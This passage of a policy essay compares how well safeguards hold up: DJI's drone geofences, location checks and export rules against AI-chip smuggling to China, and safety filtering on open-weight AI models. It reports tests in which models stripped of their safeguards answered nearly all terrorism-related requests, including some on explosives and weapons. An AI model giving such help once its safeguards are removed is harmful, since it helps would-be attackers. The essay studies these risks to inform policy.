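Liability follows a similar pattern. After the collision near Los Angeles, American prosecutors charged the pilot, not DJI. With chips, more of the legal risk falls on the companies that sell them. Breaching the Chip Security Act would violate American export law, which allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations. For open-weight models released under the MIT licence, the licence disclaims all liability for what the software does. A court could still refuse to apply that disclaimer to a victim who never agreed to it, but the victim would have to show that the developer's conduct caused the harm, which is hard if someone else altered the model first.

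### Would a legal mandate make a limit last?

The case for a mandate is strong if the danger is that the vendor loses interest. DJI ended its American zones with a blog post and an update. Under the Chip Security Act, NVIDIA could not do the same, and the government would have to justify a waiver to Congress. A mandate also applies to competitors, so no company loses sales to an American rival by having the safeguard. Customers who dislike the safeguard have to persuade legislators instead of threatening to buy elsewhere.

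Federal emission limits, for example, led American car manufacturers to fit catalytic converters from the 1975 models onwards. A converter adds to the price of a car and does very little for the buyer, so few manufacturers would have kept fitting them voluntarily. New petrol cars still have them half a century later.

Cars also provide the best example on the other side. American regulators effectively required most 1974 models to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and many disabled it. Congress outlawed the requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after the first such cars went on sale. The interlock probably saved lives, but it inconvenienced careful drivers on every trip and sometimes kept a car from starting for no good reason.

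The comparison is a reason to prefer location checks to locks. An honest data-centre owner would hardly notice the timed messages used in a location check, just as a driver hardly notices a catalytic converter. A licence that expired during an important job, or a tamper sensor that destroyed a working chip by mistake, would be more like the interlock. The owners would also be large companies with lobbyists, so they could get a law changed more easily than drivers can.

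A more basic objection is that a mandate is useful only as long as the policy it enforces lasts. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 to China after years of tighter controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the American government cares about restricting China's access to chips, which it might not continue to do. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other bills in the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Congress let such a ban lapse and the department then licensed the sales, NVIDIA's chips could accurately report that they were in China and no one would have a reason to object.

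A mandate does not by itself make a safeguard harder to bypass. It can fund better engineering and punish people who tamper, but people can exploit a firmware flaw just as easily when the check is compulsory. If foreign chips became good enough, buyers could also avoid the check by choosing a supplier the law doesn't reach. The waiver in the Chip Security Act exists partly for that situation.

A mandate would probably have kept DJI's geofence in place for longer, because DJI itself chose to end it. But the FAA never asked for a mandate, and it chose Remote ID when it made rules for the same problem. The Chip Security Act is more like Remote ID than the geofence, since it would help officials find diverted chips without shutting them off. There is no equivalent for an open-weight model on a private computer, because published weights don't send information to anyone.

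## Whom the limit must stop and how much leakage it can bear

A legal mandate can keep a limit in place, but some people will still get past it. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of the attempts it targets. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the other 10% can do.

### The same failure rate in three cases

The table uses invented numbers. Careless pilots would make 10,000 flights a year into airport airspace, and each flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an aircraft. Smugglers try to divert a million AI chips. A thousand determined people want an open-weight model's help to kill large numbers of people, and each who gets it has a 0.5% chance of success.

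| Attempts stopped | Expected drone collisions per year | Chips diverted | Chance of at least one mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5% |

A geofence that stops 90% of careless flights prevents about 90% of the collisions they would have caused, which is a success. Chip controls aim to limit a country's total computing power, so the harm also grows roughly in proportion to the share of chips diverted. If smugglers try to obtain a million chips, controls that stop 90% of them still let 100,000 through but prevent roughly 90% of the harm.

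In the last column, each of the 1,000 users fails with probability 0.995. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. A safeguard that stops 900 of them is well worth having because it cuts the expected number of successful attacks from five to 0.5, but it leaves a 39% chance of at least one. To bring that chance below 1%, it would have to stop 998 of the 1,000.

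The formula also works for drone collisions, but one collision usually does much less harm than one mass-casualty attack. When a drone hit an airliner in Canada in 2017, it caused minor damage and no casualties, according to Ricci. If collisions regularly brought down airliners, airports could tolerate very few intrusions. People also misuse AI models for fraud and harassment, and a safeguard that stopped 90% of this misuse would be a great success. The tolerable failure rate therefore depends on the harm as well as the product.

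The 99% figure is correct only if each user's chance of success is independent of the others', which is probably not the case. The users might all depend on the same model, and if its instructions contain a serious mistake, they will all fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model's help is good enough to give each user a 10% chance of success, and a 95% chance that it is useless. The average user's chance is still 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, but the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 5%. Any obstacle that all the users face, such as needing a material that suppliers monitor closely, has a similar effect.

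Differences in skill have no such effect. If five of the 1,000 were experts certain to succeed and the other 995 had no chance, the average would still be 0.5%, but an attack would be certain. Users who share what they learn could also raise one another's chances. Nobody knows how many such people there are or how often they would succeed, so the calculation only shows how quickly small risks add up.

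### Careless pilots and deliberate intruders

In 2016, the FAA counted 1,800 reports of unauthorized drones near airports or other aircraft, according to Ricci. The count doesn't separate careless flights from deliberate ones, and a pilot who glimpses a drone from the cockpit can't tell which it was.

A careless intrusion can look like an attack. Ricci names the drone crash on the White House lawn in January 2015 as an event that drew attention to fears of drone terrorism, but the pilot was an off-duty government employee who had lost control. DJI prepared its no-fly zone over Washington within days, and a geofence could have stopped a careless pilot like him.

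The closure of London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018 looks more deliberate, because the drones reportedly kept coming back after the airport reopened. It delayed more than 1,000 flights and affected more than 140,000 people. The police spent nine months and £790,000 investigating but identified no one, so the motive remains unknown. In January 2019, drone sightings over Teterboro Airport briefly held up flights at nearby Newark. Some other intruders clearly mean to break the rules. Schiller and colleagues mention smugglers who fly drugs into prisons by drone, and in 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion threatened to shut down an airport with drones.

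These cases suggest that a deliberate intruder can cause more trouble than a careless pilot, though they don't give the ratio of careless to deliberate flights. A careless pilot typically makes one bad flight, while a deliberate intruder can keep returning until an airport closes. Even if 95% of intrusions were careless and the geofence stopped all of them, the remaining 5% could still cause much of the disruption.

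### DJI's zones over Iraq and Syria

The Islamic State was the most determined opponent DJI's geofence faced. *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016) reports that a video from August 2014 first revealed that the group was flying DJI Phantoms. In October 2016, news organisations reported that a drone carrying a bomb had killed two Kurdish fighters and injured two French special forces soldiers in Iraq. In its *Statement on Media Reports of IED Incident in Iraq* (2016), DJI called such uses deplorable and noted that the authorities had not disclosed the drone's make.

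In late February 2017, DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria without announcing them. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that Kevin Finisterre, the consultant who had criticized DJI's other limits, found the zones in the company's app. He noted that they appeared around the time of an Iraqi offensive against the Islamic State in Mosul.

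About two months later, monitors reported that the group was using armed commercial drones to defend the Syrian town of Tabqa, according to The National. So the zones didn't end the group's use of commercial drones, though this doesn't prove that they failed. The drones may have come from another maker, or the zones may not have covered the town.

DJI seems not to have expected much more. Its spokesman Adam Lisberg told Vice that the geofence was for pilots who want to follow the rules, and that the goal was "not to get into an arms race" with people who might misuse its drones. The zones also affected journalists and others with good reason to fly in the two countries, who might wait several days for DJI to answer a request. A limit that barely slows armed groups can still delay law-abiding users, because they are the ones who apply for permission.

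### Chip smugglers and the volume they move

Chip smugglers mostly want to make money. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes schemes of very different sizes. Prosecutors told a court that a fake property company in Florida had sent 400 NVIDIA A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Another group allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million using invented customers in Thailand, but a company's ordinary compliance checks stopped the purchase.

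The largest case is the 2026 prosecution over servers made by Super Micro, in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy machines. In March, prosecutors announced the arrest of Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

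Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so researchers have to estimate the rest. Epoch AI used two methods and measured the results in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The first method starts from exports. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and the press had detected between 10% and 80% of all diversion, with a median of 25%. Dividing 300,000 by 25% would give 1.2 million, but Epoch AI also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, which brought its median estimate down to about 530,000.

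The second method starts from sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found some 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for what each might sell, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled the result up to include buyers who had arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
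|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, from known cases | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, from diverted exports | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

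The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Both of Epoch AI's methods rely heavily on the same newspaper investigations, and its sales method borrows from the model that CNAS (2025) used for 2024. In the exports method, almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the allegations comes from two cases, Super Micro's servers and the missing chips of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. No court has yet ruled on either case.

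Customs records offer a partly separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries can record the same legal shipment differently. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted NVIDIA chips. In one, universities and research institutions acquired the chips directly.

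On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), it was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He still said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. His testimony makes it hard for the industry to deny that smuggling happens, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many chips are smuggled.

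### How much smuggling is too much

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025. Even that small leak supplied about a third of China's total, because China had much less computing power than the United States. If better checks had stopped half the smuggling, China's total would have been about a sixth smaller, which would have slowed its developers somewhat but hardly crippled them.

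The harm also depends on where the chips end up. One Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, which is enough to run a model for customers or do research but far fewer than the 100,000 or more used in a leading training run. A single scheme that delivers 80,000 chips to one buyer is therefore more worrying than 400 separate orders of 200.

Profit drives chip smuggling, so a safeguard can help without being unbeatable. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $30,000 chip, that leaves $15,000 to $30,000 to cover the smuggler's costs, risk and profit. A bypass that needed $20,000 of laboratory work on each chip would use up most or all of that margin, but one that smugglers could copy for $150 per chip would barely reduce it. A Chinese government project would be less sensitive to price.

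### Extremists and AI models

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. For example, police say an American soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives before he blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. ChatGPT is a hosted service, so he didn't need an open-weight model.

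The organisation also tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on nearly 2,500 requests related to terrorism. The models refused 57% of the requests outright. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. More than half of the 27 gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what web searches had found.

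This evidence shows that some extremists want help from AI and that some models will give it, but not that the attacks would have failed without that help. The Las Vegas bomber was a trained soldier who could have looked up much of the same information elsewhere. No public record appears to show a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack that depended on an open-weight model.

A written answer is also far from a working weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it turned to the nerve agent sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Much of the difficulty was in production and delivery. A model that could spot a group's mistakes might remove some of that difficulty. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss was still far worse than experts at spotting such mistakes, but newer models may well be better.

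Terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, and an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards now has most of those qualities. This weakens the argument of some terrorism researchers, who expect AI to change little because of that preference. The safeguard mainly has to stop the rare person who has the skill, materials and patience to use the model's help, and that person is also better placed than most to remove the safeguard.

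### When a substitute empties a safeguard

The value of a safeguard depends on what people can use instead. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with a certain product and a 9% chance with the best substitute. Even a perfect safeguard on the product reduces the risk by only one percentage point. If the substitute gives a 2% chance, the same safeguard reduces the risk by eight points. A safeguard has little value when a substitute is about as good, costs about as much, and is available to the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

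For drones, the last condition matters most. A hobbyist can buy motors, a frame and a flight computer and build a drone without any maker's limits. Lisberg said the Islamic State was setting up "homemade drone laboratories", according to iHLS's *The Cost of Limiting Drone’s Traveling Abilities*. Careless beginners won't build a drone just to avoid a geofence they may never have heard of. They could buy from another company, and Lisberg was sure that DJI had lost some customers this way. But DJI still had 94% of the consumer market in 2021, according to Schiller and colleagues. Self-built drones therefore made the safeguard ineffective against armed groups, but it remained useful against the people it was designed to stop.

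Chinese AI chips are available to the companies that American controls target, but they are less capable and there aren't enough of them. If a Chinese chip does half the work of an American one for the same electricity, its owner needs twice as many chips and twice the power to match it. This makes AI development slower and more expensive, which is the purpose of the controls. A shortage of fast memory has probably limited how many chips China can assemble, though the shortage should ease in 2027 and 2028.

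Part of China's supposedly domestic supply also came from evading controls. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A location check on NVIDIA's chips would not stop this. CSIS also warns that controls encourage China to invest in its own chipmakers, so over time the controls may improve Chinese substitutes for NVIDIA's chips.

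A rival open-weight model is the most convenient substitute for a filtered one, because it is free and just as easy to download. Filtering one model, as Moonshot did, therefore helps only to the extent that the model would otherwise have been more dangerous than the best unfiltered one already online.

### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips abroad without breaking export rules, which for many purposes is as good as owning them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and attributes most of it to domestic companies and to chips that Chinese users reach through the cloud. If renting had remained unrestricted, stopping smugglers would have pushed many of their customers to foreign data centres instead of depriving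 them of computing power.

To close this gap, the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

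The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. An earlier American rule set national quotas of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie equated to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, it takes about 760 chips of that generation to reach the new threshold, and fewer of the newer chips.

The threshold is less than 1% of what a leading training run uses, so a Chinese developer could not rent a large cluster without its supplier needing a licence. It could try to rent 700 chips from each of 100 unrelated data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, which should prevent a single cloud company from evading the threshold by splitting up its sites. Unrelated sites might stay under the threshold. Training across them would be awkward because the chips would have to exchange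 data over slow connections, but they would be quite suitable for running a finished model.

The rule has other gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), so a company might misdescribe its work to qualify. A Chinese company might also rent through a front company in Singapore, much as smugglers have used front companies to buy servers. Data centres have to identify their end users (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), but a location check can't confirm who those users are. To confirm that, officials would have to examine contracts, payments and company ownership.

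Even an imperfect rule could make rented chips less useful, though not useless, by making them more expensive and less reliable. A developer that depends on dozens of small contracts under false names risks losing any of them in the middle of its work.

### What inspectors can find

Large AI projects are hard to hide. An NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so each chip, with its share of the server, uses roughly as much power as an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 130 megawatts before cooling. It also needs a large building, a connection to the power grid and a supply of chips from very few manufacturers. Officials can look for all of these without relying on anything inside the chips.

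Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but when NVIDIA catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, but it shows how a simple count can give investigators a reason to look for them. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its sites. Huang told senators that during the inspections, Megaspeed seemed not to want NVIDIA to look in some of the boxes.

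Inspections work less well on small or scattered shipments. Two hundred H100s draw about 260 kilowatts and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspections don't always work on large shipments either. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory NVIDIA inspection, yet Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. Once chips reach China, American officials may be able to see a data centre in satellite images, but they can't go inside to count the servers.

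The Bureau of Industry and Security may at least get more inspectors. The Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls, according to Gerut. The extra staff could make a real difference in inspecting a few hundred large data centres.

A comparable increase would not let the FAA inspect every drone. Americans had registered more than 860,000 of them by February 2022, according to Ricci, and a drone fits in a backpack. The authorities can realistically look for a drone only while it is flying, and at Gatwick they still didn't find the pilot.

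Model files are harder still to find, because a copy fits on part of a disk and its owner can make another in minutes. Someone who rents a machine to run a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 leaves a payment record, though the company that owns the machine may never learn what it ran. Running a smaller model on a laptop leaves no such record.
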